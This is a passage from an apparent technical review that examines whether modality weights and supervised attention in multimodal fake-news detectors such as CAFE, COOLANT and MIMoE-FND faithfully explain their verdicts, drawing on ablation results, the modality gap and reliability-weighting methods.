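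| Verdicts disagree, meanings differ | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| Verdicts disagree, meanings match | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.222 |

No single divergence threshold can produce these categories, because the third post counts as a disagreement at 0.017 while the second counts as an agreement at 0.138. At least one of them went to an expert whose definition it doesn't fit. This can happen because the gate only learns to predict the categories, and the classification and balancing losses also influence it. The gate's output therefore doesn't reliably show whether the text and image verdicts disagreed, but anyone can see that directly from the two scores.

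Supervising the gate improved accuracy from 91.6% to 92.8% on Weibo, from 88.7% to 89.5% on GossipCop and from 92.2% to 95.6% on Weibo-21, a newer Chinese dataset. Supervising it with only one of the two checks reduced accuracy on Weibo to 81.5%, below the 88.8% reached with text alone. Liu, Yao and colleagues conclude that the gate needs both checks, but a fall of ten points suggests that training with only one went wrong, perhaps by leaving some experts poorly trained.

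### One number or several

Miao and colleagues object that ambiguity-guided methods reduce a complicated relation between text and image to a single number. IMEX-FND has five weights, one each for evidence found only in the text, only in the image, and only in the combined stream, one for evidence the streams share, and one for evidence that arises only when the streams are put together. In two of their four examples, a claim with a mismatched photograph gets a weight of 0.62 for evidence that arises in combination, and a spliced image gets 0.71 for evidence found only in the image. These weights could separate the fish tweet from the chewing-gum tweet, which COOLANT's target can't do.

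Training the experts by replacing streams with noise improves performance slightly. Without it and its associated losses, the average F1 score on Weibo fell from 0.940 to 0.932. Miao and colleagues also confirm that posts are harder to classify when the modalities disagree. On Weibo, the F1 score was 0.962 when text-only and image-only predictions agreed and 0.862 when they conflicted.

The average weights are less convincing. Miao and colleagues say that they match how much each dataset relies on each modality, and on Gossipcop the image expert averages 0.268, well above an equal share of 0.2. But the images in Gossipcop are nearly useless for telling real from fake. Ying and colleagues found that close to half of them are celebrity faces. Zhou and colleagues' image-only model got 81.4% right by calling almost everything real, and always answering "real" would have scored 80.7%. IMEX-FND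 might still rely on images that don't help it, but only removing the images from the trained model would show that.

Some other detectors also use ambiguity or uncertainty but are presented only as improving detection. *MDF* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also represents each modality as a Gaussian distribution, but uses it to model noise within that modality, such as a blurred picture or garbled text. It then weighs the modalities with a graph attention network and Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Text and image can therefore get different weights for a stated reason, which CAFE's comparison of the two distributions doesn't allow. *Cross-modal Ambiguity Learning with Heterogeneous Interaction Analysis For Rumor Detection* (Fan, Zhu and Xiao, 2025) presents CAHIA, a rumour detector that uses ambiguity to choose between fusion strategies and adds data on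 how users interact with posts.

| Detector | What sets the weights or the fusion route | What the paper says it improves |
|---|---|---|
| COOLANT | Labels and an ambiguity target | Accuracy and interpretability |
| FND-CLIP | Labels, with CLIP similarity scaling the cross-modal feature | Accuracy |
| BMR | Each view's own prediction | Accuracy and interpretability |
| MDF | Modelled noise and evidence theory | Accuracy |
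| MIMoE-FND | Agreement between verdicts and CLIP similarity | Accuracy and interpretability |
| CAHIA | Ambiguity between text and image | Accuracy |
| IMEX-FND | Labels, with experts trained by replacing streams | Accuracy and interpretability |

Some recent detectors still train their weights without a target. *MM-FusionNet* (2025) uses a gate to compute sigmoid weights for text and image, and learns them from the labels alone. *DIVER* (2026) multiplies each branch of its model by an "estimated reliability", which is also learned from the labels, with no separate measure of reliability to match. A second set of attention weights then scales the branches again. When DIVER skips some of its visual analysis, a mask sets the attention weights of the skipped branches to exactly zero, which correctly shows that those branches added nothing to the fused feature.

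*When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) uses separate branches to weigh features and detect clashes. The first branch weighs the text, image and CLIP features with a softmax gate. The second compares the whole image and small patches of it with the whole text and single tokens, and makes its own prediction from the inconsistencies. In the cremation post, a conflict between the word "cremated" and the smiling mouth could raise the second branch's score directly, so a moderator would not have to infer the conflict from a modality weight.

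## Does training attention toward a target make it more faithful?

Like COOLANT, other methods add a loss that pulls attention or modality weights toward chosen values, such as human annotations, object outlines or the error of each sensor. The added loss usually changes the weights as intended, but most studies don't test whether the new weights describe the model's decisions any better.

### Matching the target without changing the decision

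A network can meet a target for a modality weight without changing its decisions, because the weight has no fixed scale. In the earlier example, the text of the cremation post had a weight of 0.8 and a feature effect of 0.5, so it added 0.4 to the score. If a developer adds a loss with a target of 0.2 for that weight, the network can meet the target exactly and raise the feature effect to 2, so the text still adds 0.4. This works for any positive target if the rest of the network can rescale the feature effects. If the target is the same for every post, the final layer only has to multiply its coefficients by a constant. If the target varies, the encoders have to adjust the features for each post, which is harder but possible because they process the same inputs as the gate.

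Pruthi and colleagues' models compensated in this way after training meant to mislead, but models can also compensate when no one intends to mislead. The classification loss rewards correct scores and the extra loss rewards weights near the target, but neither depends on how much each input contributes.

A classifier doesn't always compensate for the weights it is trained to match. If the target is a low weight for a broken sensor, amplifying the noise again wouldn't improve its predictions. Compensation helps most when the target conflicts with how useful each modality is to the classifier, which is also when the weights would mislead a reader most. Matching the target therefore isn't evidence that the weights are faithful, and a researcher still has to test this by changing the inputs and observing the output.

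Accuracy also can't show whether trained attention is faithful. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that supervising a text model's attention can make it more plausible without reducing accuracy, and treats faithfulness as a separate property. Accuracy could stay the same whether the model switched to equally useful words or kept using the old ones under new attention weights.

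### Accuracy gains from irrelevant targets

Training a model toward a target may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the target's content. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, which train a model's answers to be sensitive to chosen regions of a photograph. On VQA-CP v2, a dataset that penalises guessing from the question alone, the model scored 40.1% without either method. HINT raised this to 48.2% with regions based on human cues and 48.0% with irrelevant regions, while SCR raised it to 49.1% and 49.2% respectively. Accuracy also improved with random importance scores that changed in every pass through the training data.

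Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 71% and 76%, so the extra loss probably helped by keeping the model from overfitting the training questions. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that flawed data hid the benefits of such supervision. On average, more than half of the objects that the usual matching procedure marked as relevant were irrelevant, and many test questions were about things missing from the model's image features. Better regions might therefore help more, but this doesn't show that the earlier gains came from models learning to use the right regions.

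### Training heatmaps toward object outlines

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did test faithfulness by changing inputs. They trained image classifiers so that their heatmaps would match segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the object. They computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which multiplies each of the network's internal feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and then averages the results. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the average heat inside the mask and $h_{\text{out}}$ the average heat outside it, the training loss is

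$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels and $\lambda$ was 1.

They trained six networks on each of three datasets (breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers) with ten-fold cross-validation. The overlap between heatmap and mask (intersection divided by union) was 2–14% without supervision and 34–81% with it. This increase shows only that training with the loss moved the heatmaps toward the masks.

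To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels from hottest to coldest on the heatmap and recorded the model's confidence. They also started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are restored. The area under each confidence curve summarises the result.

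| CAMAL compared with | Area when removing pixels (lower is better) | Area when inserting pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision from regions chosen by CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| No supervision | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

The paper's headline improvement of over 35% is relative to CLIP-based supervision. The gain over ordinary training is much smaller, and small compared with the increase in overlap. The two rows also suggest that training toward a poor target made the heatmaps less faithful, which the paper doesn't discuss. If CAMAL scored about the same in both sets of training runs, supervision from CLIP's regions produced a removal area about 40% higher than no supervision, and an insertion area about 20% lower.

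This was not apparent from accuracy. CAMAL was more accurate than the unsupervised models in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, but more accurate than the CLIP-supervised models in only nine. Hundal and colleagues conclude that supervision improves accuracy however the regions are obtained, much as it did in the experiments with irrelevant regions.

The confidence curves come from different trained models, which could differ in their sensitivity to black pixels. Greater sensitivity alone would lower the removal area whatever the heatmap, but it should also lower the insertion area, and CAMAL's was higher. More seriously, Hundal and colleagues didn't test the new heatmaps, or the masks themselves, on the unsupervised models. If those models' confidence also collapsed when the object was removed, part of the gain would come from heatmaps that outline the object better, not from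 a change in what the model relies on.

CAMAL is also a favourable case because it uses Grad-CAM, which multiplies feature maps by gradients. If a network doubles a feature map and a later layer halves its effect, the gradient halves and the product is unchanged, so the network can't satisfy the loss by this kind of rescaling. A modality weight contains no gradient, so rescaling can satisfy a loss on it. Another advantage is that CAMAL's masks are mostly human-verified outlines of the object to be named, while there is no equivalent annotation for how much a photograph should count in judging a post.

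### Training sensor weights toward each sensor's error

For modality weights, a target can come from how well each input does by itself. Shim, Zhao and colleagues took this approach in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019), after finding that an existing gated network, NetGated, gave inconsistent weights. One task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from nine channels of motion-sensor data. They replaced eight of the channels with noise and looked at the weight on one acceleration channel. NetGated often gave that channel a weight of about 0.4 when it was noise, and a low weight when it was the only clean channel.

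Their remedy, ARGate, adds a small classifier for each sensor during training. A sensor whose classifier has a high loss $\ell_k$ on an example gets a low target, computed from $e^{-\ell_k^2}$ and normalised across sensors. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \alpha \sum_k a_k \ell_k + \beta \sum_k (a_k - g_k)^2,$$

where $a_k$ is the weight on sensor $k$, $g_k$ is its target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed coefficients. The single-sensor classifiers need the true label to compute their losses, so the developers discard them after training, and the gate has to judge each sensor from the data alone.

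With these targets, the channel's weight stayed between about 0.06 and 0.1 when the channel was noise, and was mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean one. An equal share would be 0.11. This clearly passes the corruption test, though Shim and colleagues show it for one channel under one pattern of failure.

| Clean channels (the rest uniform noise) | No gate | NetGated | ARGate, shared layers only | ARGate with targets | ARGate with learned targets |
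|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 94.1% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Five | 86.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| One | 62.1% | 62.9% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 69.6% |

The middle ARGate columns show how much the targets add to a version that only shares layers between the main network and the single-sensor classifiers. The targets helped most when nearly every channel had failed, and slightly lowered accuracy when five channels were clean. With 2,947 test examples and one accuracy figure per setting, differences of less than a percentage point could be due to chance.

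In the last column, another network learns how to turn the losses into targets. Its only firm constraint is that a sensor's target must never rise as that sensor's loss rises, which even a constant target would satisfy. The squared term trains the target as well as the weight, so the target can move toward the weights it is supposed to correct. COOLANT's loss has the same weakness if its gradients reach the ambiguity score.

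Shim and colleagues say that fusion weights should reflect the "integrity and importance" of each modality. They tested integrity by checking whether a sensor's weight fell when that sensor failed. They did not test importance by removing sensors from the trained model to see whether those with larger weights had more effect on its answers.

### Setting weights from an explanation method

If weights make poor explanations, one could instead compute the weights from explanations. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) trained seven classifiers, or experts, to recognise emotions in television dialogue: one each for text, voice and face, one for each pair, and one for all three. For each clip, they used SHAP to score how much each input value affected each expert's output. They then reduced the magnitudes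 of those scores to one number per expert and applied a softmax to the seven numbers to get the weights.

The results depended heavily on how the scores were reduced. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, and its maximum for seven experts is ln 7, or about 1.9459.

| Reduction | Entropy of the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 1.9454 | 0.567 |
| Median size | 1.9459 | 0.568 |
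| Sum of sizes | 0.3912 | 0.596 |

With the mean or median, the weights were almost exactly equal for every clip. With the sum, the expert that used all three modalities had the largest weight on every test clip. An entropy of 0.3912 is equivalent to about 1.5 equally weighted experts. The resulting F1 score was practically the same as that of the three-modality expert alone (0.5955), so the weighting had mostly reproduced a single classifier. Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar acknowledge that neither version adapted usefully to the clip.

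The number of inputs explains much of this. The text expert has 768 inputs and the three-modality expert has 2,048. If their average scores are 0.002 and 0.001, the mean favours the text expert, but the sums are about 1.5 and 2.0, which favours the three-modality expert. The softmax, at the temperature of 0.7 that the researchers selected, gives the experts practically equal weights when their means differ by 0.001, while sums can differ by enough to give one expert most of the weight.

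An attribution's size shows how far the inputs moved an expert's output, but not whether they moved it in the right direction. An expert that is confidently wrong about a clip can therefore have very large attributions, and no choice of reduction would fix this. A good weight has to depend on how likely the expert is to be right, or on what it adds to the other experts, and SHAP doesn't measure either.

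A near-total weight on the three-modality expert would not mean that the decision came from combining modalities, either. On this dataset, a text-only classifier scored 0.594 and a classifier with all three inputs scored 0.602, and the two did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers. So the dominant expert may have relied mostly on the text.

### Setting weights from confidence

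A more direct way to estimate how likely a modality is to be right is to use its own confidence. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) has each modality produce non-negative evidence for every class. Its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + E},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $E$ is the total evidence, and modalities with less uncertainty count for more in the combined decision. The paper says that reporting uncertainty along with a decision provides interpretability.

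Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, worked out when such weights should help. For models that add up weighted single-modality predictions, $s = \sum_m a_m z_m$, they derived an upper bound on the expected error that includes the covariance between each weight and that modality's own loss. The bound is no higher than for fixed weights if each weight has the same average as in the fixed-weight model and doesn't tend to rise with the modality's loss. The actual error could still be higher than with fixed weights, because the result compares only the bounds.

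Their method, QMF, lowers a modality's weight as its estimated uncertainty rises. During training, it also compares examples so that a modality gets less weight on those that were harder to classify from it. On a dataset of food photographs with text, the correlation between weight and loss was 0.50 in magnitude on clean data and 0.74 under heavy noise, compared with 0.16 and 0.27 for weights from the evidence formula. A correlation of 0.50 means the weight accounts for about a quarter of the variation in loss, which is useful but limited. On two datasets of indoor scenes, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found only mild correlations.

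Later methods base the weight on different quantities. *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (2024) predicts the probability that a modality gives to the true class instead of its loss, which has no upper limit and is hard to predict. It also raises a modality's weight when the others do badly, and *AGF-Net* (2026) reuses this condition for emotion recognition. Under this condition, blurring a photograph could raise the text's weight even if the text stays the same. *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) trains each modality's uncertainty to equal its prediction error and weights the modalities by the inverse of that uncertainty.

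*General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) warns that, without such a target, a stand-in such as the variance of a feature may not reflect how reliable the prediction is. The retinal-disease model in *RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) learns its "reliability" values from the diagnostic labels alone, and the paper says that the word "reliability" in the method's name does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

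### Comparing confidence across modalities

Confidence estimates from separate branches of a network may not be on a common scale. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the evidence formula can have this problem. With two classes and evidence of 3 and 1, the uncertainty is 2/6, or 0.33. With evidence of 30 and 10, the ratio is still three to one, but the uncertainty is 0.05. Ordinary training doesn't determine the scale, and making one branch deeper changed its uncertainty on identical inputs.

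The sarcasm detector in *URMF* (2026) has a similar sensitivity. It sets weights in proportion to $e^{1/v}$, where $v$ is a modality's average variance. If the variances are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, although one variance is still twice the other. *URMF* calls each weighted feature a "modality contribution".

Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced the separate uncertainties with a router that takes all the inputs and weights one expert per modality plus a joint one. An expert's average weight correlated strongly with its overall accuracy (0.78), but across individual items, its weight correlated only weakly with whether it was right (0.18). The router had mostly learned which experts are good in general, so its weights do little to explain why the model reached a particular verdict.

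### Reliability without contribution

Even if these problems were solved and the weight tracked each modality's chance of being right, it would show how far the model should trust that modality, not how much the modality contributed. The contribution also depends on the prediction that the weight multiplies, as with BioSync's quality gate. A highly trusted modality adds almost nothing if its prediction is close to neutral.

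To measure reliability, *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds known amounts of noise to the inputs and trains an estimator to recover the amount, so the training target is known to be correct. Weights based on ordinary variance estimates barely reacted to mild noise in the video and left considerable weight on video that was ruined. With the new estimator, the video's weight fell smoothly toward zero. However, such a target covers only damage that researchers can add, and a skilfully doctored photograph may contain no noise.

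To measure how much a model depends on each modality, Wei and colleagues drop each one and record how much the output changes. On a dataset of acted emotions, audio scored 1.6 and video 0.4, out of a total of 2. They divide by these scores when setting the weights, so that video, which is harder to learn from, isn't suppressed twice. With clean inputs, the final weights are about 0.2 for audio and 0.8 for video. Reading these as shares of the decision would reverse the measured dependence, which is 80% audio and 20% video. Multiplying each weight by its dependence score gives 0.32 for both, so even after the correction, 0.8 would overstate the video's part.

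Reliability weights of this kind, like ARGate's targets, also measure each modality alone. In the exclusive-or task, the text and the photograph would therefore seem equally useless, although together they decide every case. The cremation post has a milder version of this problem. An image-only classifier would probably classify the smiling photograph as genuine, so a weight trained to track that classifier's errors should be low, even though recognizing the post for what it is depends on the clash between the photograph and the text.

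## Has ambiguity guidance made the weights more interpretable?

Wang and colleagues say that ambiguity guidance makes COOLANT's weighting more interpretable. This is true only if the ambiguity score tracks a real disagreement between text and image, the weights follow the score, and the weights match what drives the verdict. In CAFE, the weights follow the score by definition. There is little evidence for the other two conditions, and the one published experiment that removed text or images from CAFE gave results that the model's weights don't reflect.

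### Four meanings of ambiguity

Papers on fake-news detection use "ambiguity" and similar words for at least four situations: a post's text and image features lie far apart, the picture shows something other than what the text describes, a text-only classifier and an image-only classifier reach different verdicts, or neither classifier has enough evidence to classify the post correctly. Chen and colleagues define ambiguity as conflicting verdicts, compute it from the distance between features, and use it to decide when CAFE needs the combined evidence. CAFE therefore works as described only if conflicting verdicts, distant features and a need for combined evidence usually occur together.

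Four fake posts that Liu, Yao and colleagues use to introduce MIMoE-FND show how they come apart.

| Fake post | Do text and picture match in meaning? | Text-only verdict | Image-only verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tourist throws burning cigarette butts at a giant yellow duck, with a picture of the duck | Yes | Fake | Fake |
| A celebrity couple plan to start a family, with a picture of the couple | Yes | Real | Fake |
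| A city plans a huge waste incinerator, with a picture of a car crash | No | Fake | Real |
| An entertainment story, with a picture of an unrelated celebrity | No | Real | Real |

The last post is a problem for any definition based on conflicting verdicts. With only two labels, two classifiers that are both wrong must agree, so their verdicts never conflict on posts that neither classifier gets right. Those are the posts where comparing text with picture could help most. When the verdicts conflict, one of them is right, and it may be best to trust that modality. In MIMoE-FND's case study, both single-modality classifiers labelled a fake post about a couple who rarely smile as real, but the complete model gave it 0.73 and correctly classified it as fake.

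How often verdicts conflict also depends on the classifiers. Chen and colleagues' figures imply a conflict on about 45% of Weibo posts. Miao and colleagues report F1 scores for Weibo of 0.962 when the verdicts agree, 0.862 when they conflict and 0.940 overall. These scores suggest a conflict on only about a fifth of posts, though the estimate is rough because F1 scores don't average exactly.

Feature distance can mislead too. If the picture in the tweet about the woman with 14 children has features far from the text's, CAFE's rule lowers the weight on the text, even though the text is the one input that determines the correct label. *When Local Semantics Disagree* gives examples of mismatches with opposite implications. A fake report of an eruption of Mauna Loa uses a photograph of a different volcano. The features of the two volcanoes are probably similar, so the distance would be small,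 even though the mismatch makes the post fake. A real science story about a 25-kilometre quantum link uses a conceptual illustration, which may have features far from the text's but is harmless.

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *IDO*, measured two kinds of disagreement separately. For the first, they subtracted a post's CLIP similarity from 1. For the second, they trained a text classifier and an image classifier and took the difference between their predicted probabilities. Both measures were higher on average for fake posts than for real ones. The researchers did not report how closely the two measures agree from post to post, so these results don't show whether one can substitute for the other.

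Their detector, IDO, also trains the distance between text and image features to follow the difference between the predictions made from each, so pairs with similar predictions move together and other pairs move apart. This gives distance a stated meaning, which CAFE's score lacks, but it measures disagreement between predictions rather than semantic mismatch. The loss also compares texts with pictures from other posts, so it would pull the cremation story toward a picture of a football match if the two had similar predictions.

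More detailed comparisons have difficulties of their own. *When Local Semantics Disagree* calculates the inconsistency between a word and an image patch as one minus the attention between them. Each word's attention sums to 1 across the patches, so its average inconsistency is always

$$1 - \frac{1}{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of patches. With 196 patches this is 0.995, whether or not the picture shows anything related to the word. The numbers can identify the patch that fits a word best, but they can't by themselves establish that any patch fits. Later layers combine them with the patch features and may recover some of that information.

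The obvious way to find out what a score measures is to ask people whether each post's text and picture match, then compare their answers with the score. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for CAFE or COOLANT.

### Matching pairs that lie far apart

An ambiguity score could also be high even when the text and picture match. *Mind the Gap* (2022) embedded photographs and their captions with CLIP and found the image and text vectors in two completely separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. The gap appeared even in models with random weights, and the paper found that contrastive training preserves it.

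Later papers disagree about the cause. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, that only a few dimensions drive it, and that the contrastive loss can narrow it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the suspected causes, including wrongly paired captions, in an idealised setting. A gap still remained after training, which the paper attributes to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, such as insufficient training. It also notes that narrowing the gap after training, by shifting one modality or deleting a few dimensions, can make a model worse at its tasks. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as often pronounced in models like CLIP.

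A contrastive loss can tolerate a gap because it rewards a text for being closer to its own picture than other texts are, not for being close in absolute terms. COOLANT's loss uses the probabilities

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,v_i\cdot t_k/\tau}},$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $t_j$ is the vector of text $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature. Suppose we add the same vector to every text, at right angles to all the original texts and pictures. None of the products $v_i\cdot t_j$ changes. COOLANT also scales its vectors to length 1, which would shrink all the products by the same factor, but a lower temperature cancels that. The texts and pictures can therefore move far apart while the loss stays exactly the same. CAFE's cosine loss does penalise such a gap. However, CAFE then passes the aligned features through separate variational encoders, which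 could create a new one.

The effect on the ambiguity score depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a model has two hidden numbers, both with standard deviations of 1. On one, every text lies a distance $\delta$ from its picture. The other is 0 for cheerful inputs and 1 for mournful ones, and cheerful inputs are as common among the texts as among the pictures. A matching post then has a divergence of $\delta^2/2$, a clashing one has $(\delta^2+1)/2$, and the dataset-level divergence is $\delta^2/2$. CAFE divides by the dataset-level figure, so

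$$r_{\text{match}} = 1, \qquad r_{\text{clash}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\delta^2}.$$

| Gap $\delta$ | Score of a matching post | Score of a clashing post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.739 |

The clashing post always scores higher, but with a gap of 5 the difference is less than 0.01, so no one could tell from a single post's weights whether it matches or clashes. Scores would be even harder to tell apart in a program that leaves out the division, because every post would score above 0.9999. Researchers could check for such a gap by computing the hidden distributions for ordinary captioned photographs, but there seems to be no published check for either detector.

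### Matching pairs from real news only

CAFE and COOLANT learn what a matching pair looks like from real news alone, so the distance between text and image features can reflect whether a post is real or fake. The alignment networks are trained to bring together the texts and pictures of real posts, many of which may share an agency's prose style and professional photography. They are never trained on a fake post whose picture fits its text, such as the one about the yellow duck. Such a post could get a high ambiguity score just because it doesn't resemble real news.

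As Wang and colleagues describe their matching task, the fake-news label could affect the score even more directly. They label a pair 1 if its text and image come from the same piece of real news, and 0 "otherwise". If the pairs labelled 0 include fake posts with their own pictures, COOLANT's matching task is partly a fake-news detection task, and a high score would repeat the verdict without explaining it.

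Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the text and picture of real news always match. *When Local Semantics Disagree* adds that a clash in mood between text and scene may be suspicious in political news but normal in entertainment. Its detector therefore adjusts its inconsistency features according to the post's subject area and the most similar posts in a stored collection, whereas CAFE and COOLANT apply one rule to all subjects.

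Some of the association between distance and falsehood is probably genuine, because the CLIP similarity that Zhou, Hong and colleagues measured doesn't come from training on real and fake labels. But fake posts would score higher whether the score tracked mismatch or had only learned the label, so a researcher has to compare posts with the same label to tell which it does. A score that tracks mismatch should be higher for the incinerator post than for the duck post, though both are fake, and higher for a real story with a conceptual illustration than for a real story with a photograph of the event.

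### What the papers report about the weights

COOLANT's guidance pulls the weights toward the score but doesn't guarantee a match, so how closely they follow it has to be measured. The simplest measure would be the correlation between weights and targets on the test posts, which Wang and colleagues don't report. They also don't report any individual modality weights, even for the four tweets they use to motivate the method.

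Their qualitative evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map and are designed to keep neighbouring vectors together. Wang and colleagues plotted the features that enter the final classifier, using Weibo test posts, and found a clearer boundary between real and fake posts for the complete model than for five reduced versions. Like the accuracy results, the plots reflect how well the model separates the two classes. A detector with meaningless weights could produce the same plots if its features separated the classes equally well.

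Most of the related detectors disclose more about their weights, though seldom enough to test them.

| Detector | Evidence beyond accuracy and ablations | Information about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CAFE | Agreement between text-only and image-only detectors | A formula that determines them |
| VCLMMF | Results on posts reworded by a language model | A formula that determines them |
| COOLANT | t-SNE plots | None for any post |
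| FND-CLIP | Relation between similarity and label | Values for several chosen posts |
| BMR | Predictions from single views | Curves relating weights to predictions |
| MIMoE-FND | Case study | Gate values for four chosen posts |
| IMEX-FND | Results on posts with agreeing and conflicting verdicts | Dataset averages and values for four chosen posts |

None of these papers seems to report replacing a trained model's weights with their averages, comparing each post's weights with the effect of removing an input, or asking people to use the weights.

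Printed examples can still be informative. For one fake celebrity story, MIMoE-FND's gate assigned a weight of 0.60 to "verdicts disagree, meanings match", 0.34 to "verdicts agree, meanings match", and 0.06 to the other two categories combined. It therefore put 94% of its weight on matching meanings but only 65% on disagreeing verdicts, even though the separate text and image scores were far apart, at 0.98 and 0.42.

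In Miao and colleagues' examples for IMEX-FND, the weights fit the descriptions of the posts well. An exaggerated text with a neutral image gets a weight of 0.68 for evidence found only in the text, and a picture that corroborates its caption gets 0.57 for shared evidence. But Miao and colleagues chose all four posts, and the model classified all of them correctly. They could have run a much better test by applying the noise replacements from their training method to test posts and checking whether the verdict changed most when noise replaced the stream with the largest weight.

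### Taking away the text or the picture

The exception is an experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*. They compared five classifiers, including CAFE and BMR, on GossipCop, Weibo and Twitter. They removed a picture by replacing it with a plain white image, and a text by replacing it with the same number of padding tokens, which carry no words. In two further versions, they replaced each post's picture or text with that of another post.

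Accuracy fell far more without a post's own text than without its own picture. In most cases, replacing the picture with a white image or another post's picture did not change accuracy significantly. CAFE gives the text and image features identical weights on every post, so those weights do not reflect how much more accuracy depends on the text.

The result also counts against reading CAFE's cross-modal weight, which is never smaller than the other two, as a share of the decision. If many decisions had depended on comparing text with picture, swapping in pictures from other posts should have disrupted them, especially for real posts, where the original picture matched the text. The cross-modal feature may still have been important because it also carried information about the text.

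The experiment measures accuracy over whole datasets, so it can't test the weights for a particular post. Wang, Li and colleagues also don't make clear whether they retrained each classifier on the altered posts. If they did, the results may not show which input the original CAFE used.

They also measured contribution by entropy, which is low when a prediction is confident. The picture's contribution is

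$$G_{\text{image}} = H(y \mid \text{text}) - H(y \mid \text{text, image}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted label $y$. On this measure too, text contributed most, and pictures contributed little or even had a negative effect. But the measure records changes in confidence, not changes of verdict. If a photograph moves the probability of "fake" from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps for good reason, its contribution is −0.18. If it moves the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, reversing the verdict, its contribution is zero. The drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence.

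Wang, Li and colleagues respond to the imbalance with RETSIMD, which splits the text into segments, generates an image for each one, and adds these images to the original picture. They report that this raises the contribution of the image modality. But the added images are generated from the text, so the image modality can contribute more even if the posted photograph matters no more than before.

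IDO avoids modality weights altogether. Its published formula for the verdict is

$$\hat y = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\lambda_{\text{FSD}} + \lambda_{\text{ICL}}),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{FSD}}$ depends on whether the similarity between text and picture is more typical of real or of fake posts, and $\lambda_{\text{ICL}}$ is the size of the difference between the text and image predictions. Each term's contribution to the score before the sigmoid is exact, which no weight in CAFE or COOLANT can offer. Leaving out the prediction difference lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on three datasets, compared with 0.5 to 1.1 for the similarity term.

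The signs in the printed formula are puzzling, however. $\lambda_{\text{FSD}}$ is positive when a post's similarity looks typical of real news, and $\lambda_{\text{ICL}}$ grows with a disagreement that is more common in fake news, yet both push the verdict in the same direction. Either the formula contains an error or these quantities mean something different in the trained networks than they do in the paper. Anyone who wants to use them to explain a verdict would first have to find out which.

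### Datasets that one modality can nearly solve

Wang, Li and colleagues' result may owe as much to the datasets as to CAFE. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained text-only and image-only versions of their detector, with these accuracies:

| Dataset | Text only | Image only | Complete MIMoE-FND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 88.8% | 81.8% | 92.8% |
| GossipCop | 88.2% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Weibo-21 | 92.5% | 84.3% | 95.6% |

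On GossipCop, adding images and the components that combine them with the text raised performance by 1.3 points. The image-only version did hardly better than labeling every post real, and its F1 score for fake posts was 0.363. A moderator relying on CAFE's equal weights would still take the celebrity's photograph as seriously as the story.

Images may be more informative than text in the Twitter dataset. *KEN* (2025) reports 91.2% accuracy there from images alone and 83.0% from text alone, whereas on Weibo text did better (90.5%, against 77.7% for images). The image-only figure for Twitter is higher than the 90.0% that COOLANT reached with both inputs, though the two papers may have prepared the data differently. A likely reason is that the dataset reuses images heavily, with about 31 tweets per image according to *SEER* (2025). A classifier that has memorised which images accompany hoaxes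 could do well without comparing them with the text. Wang, Li and colleagues found text more important even on Twitter, so which input matters more seems to depend on the model or on how researchers split the data.

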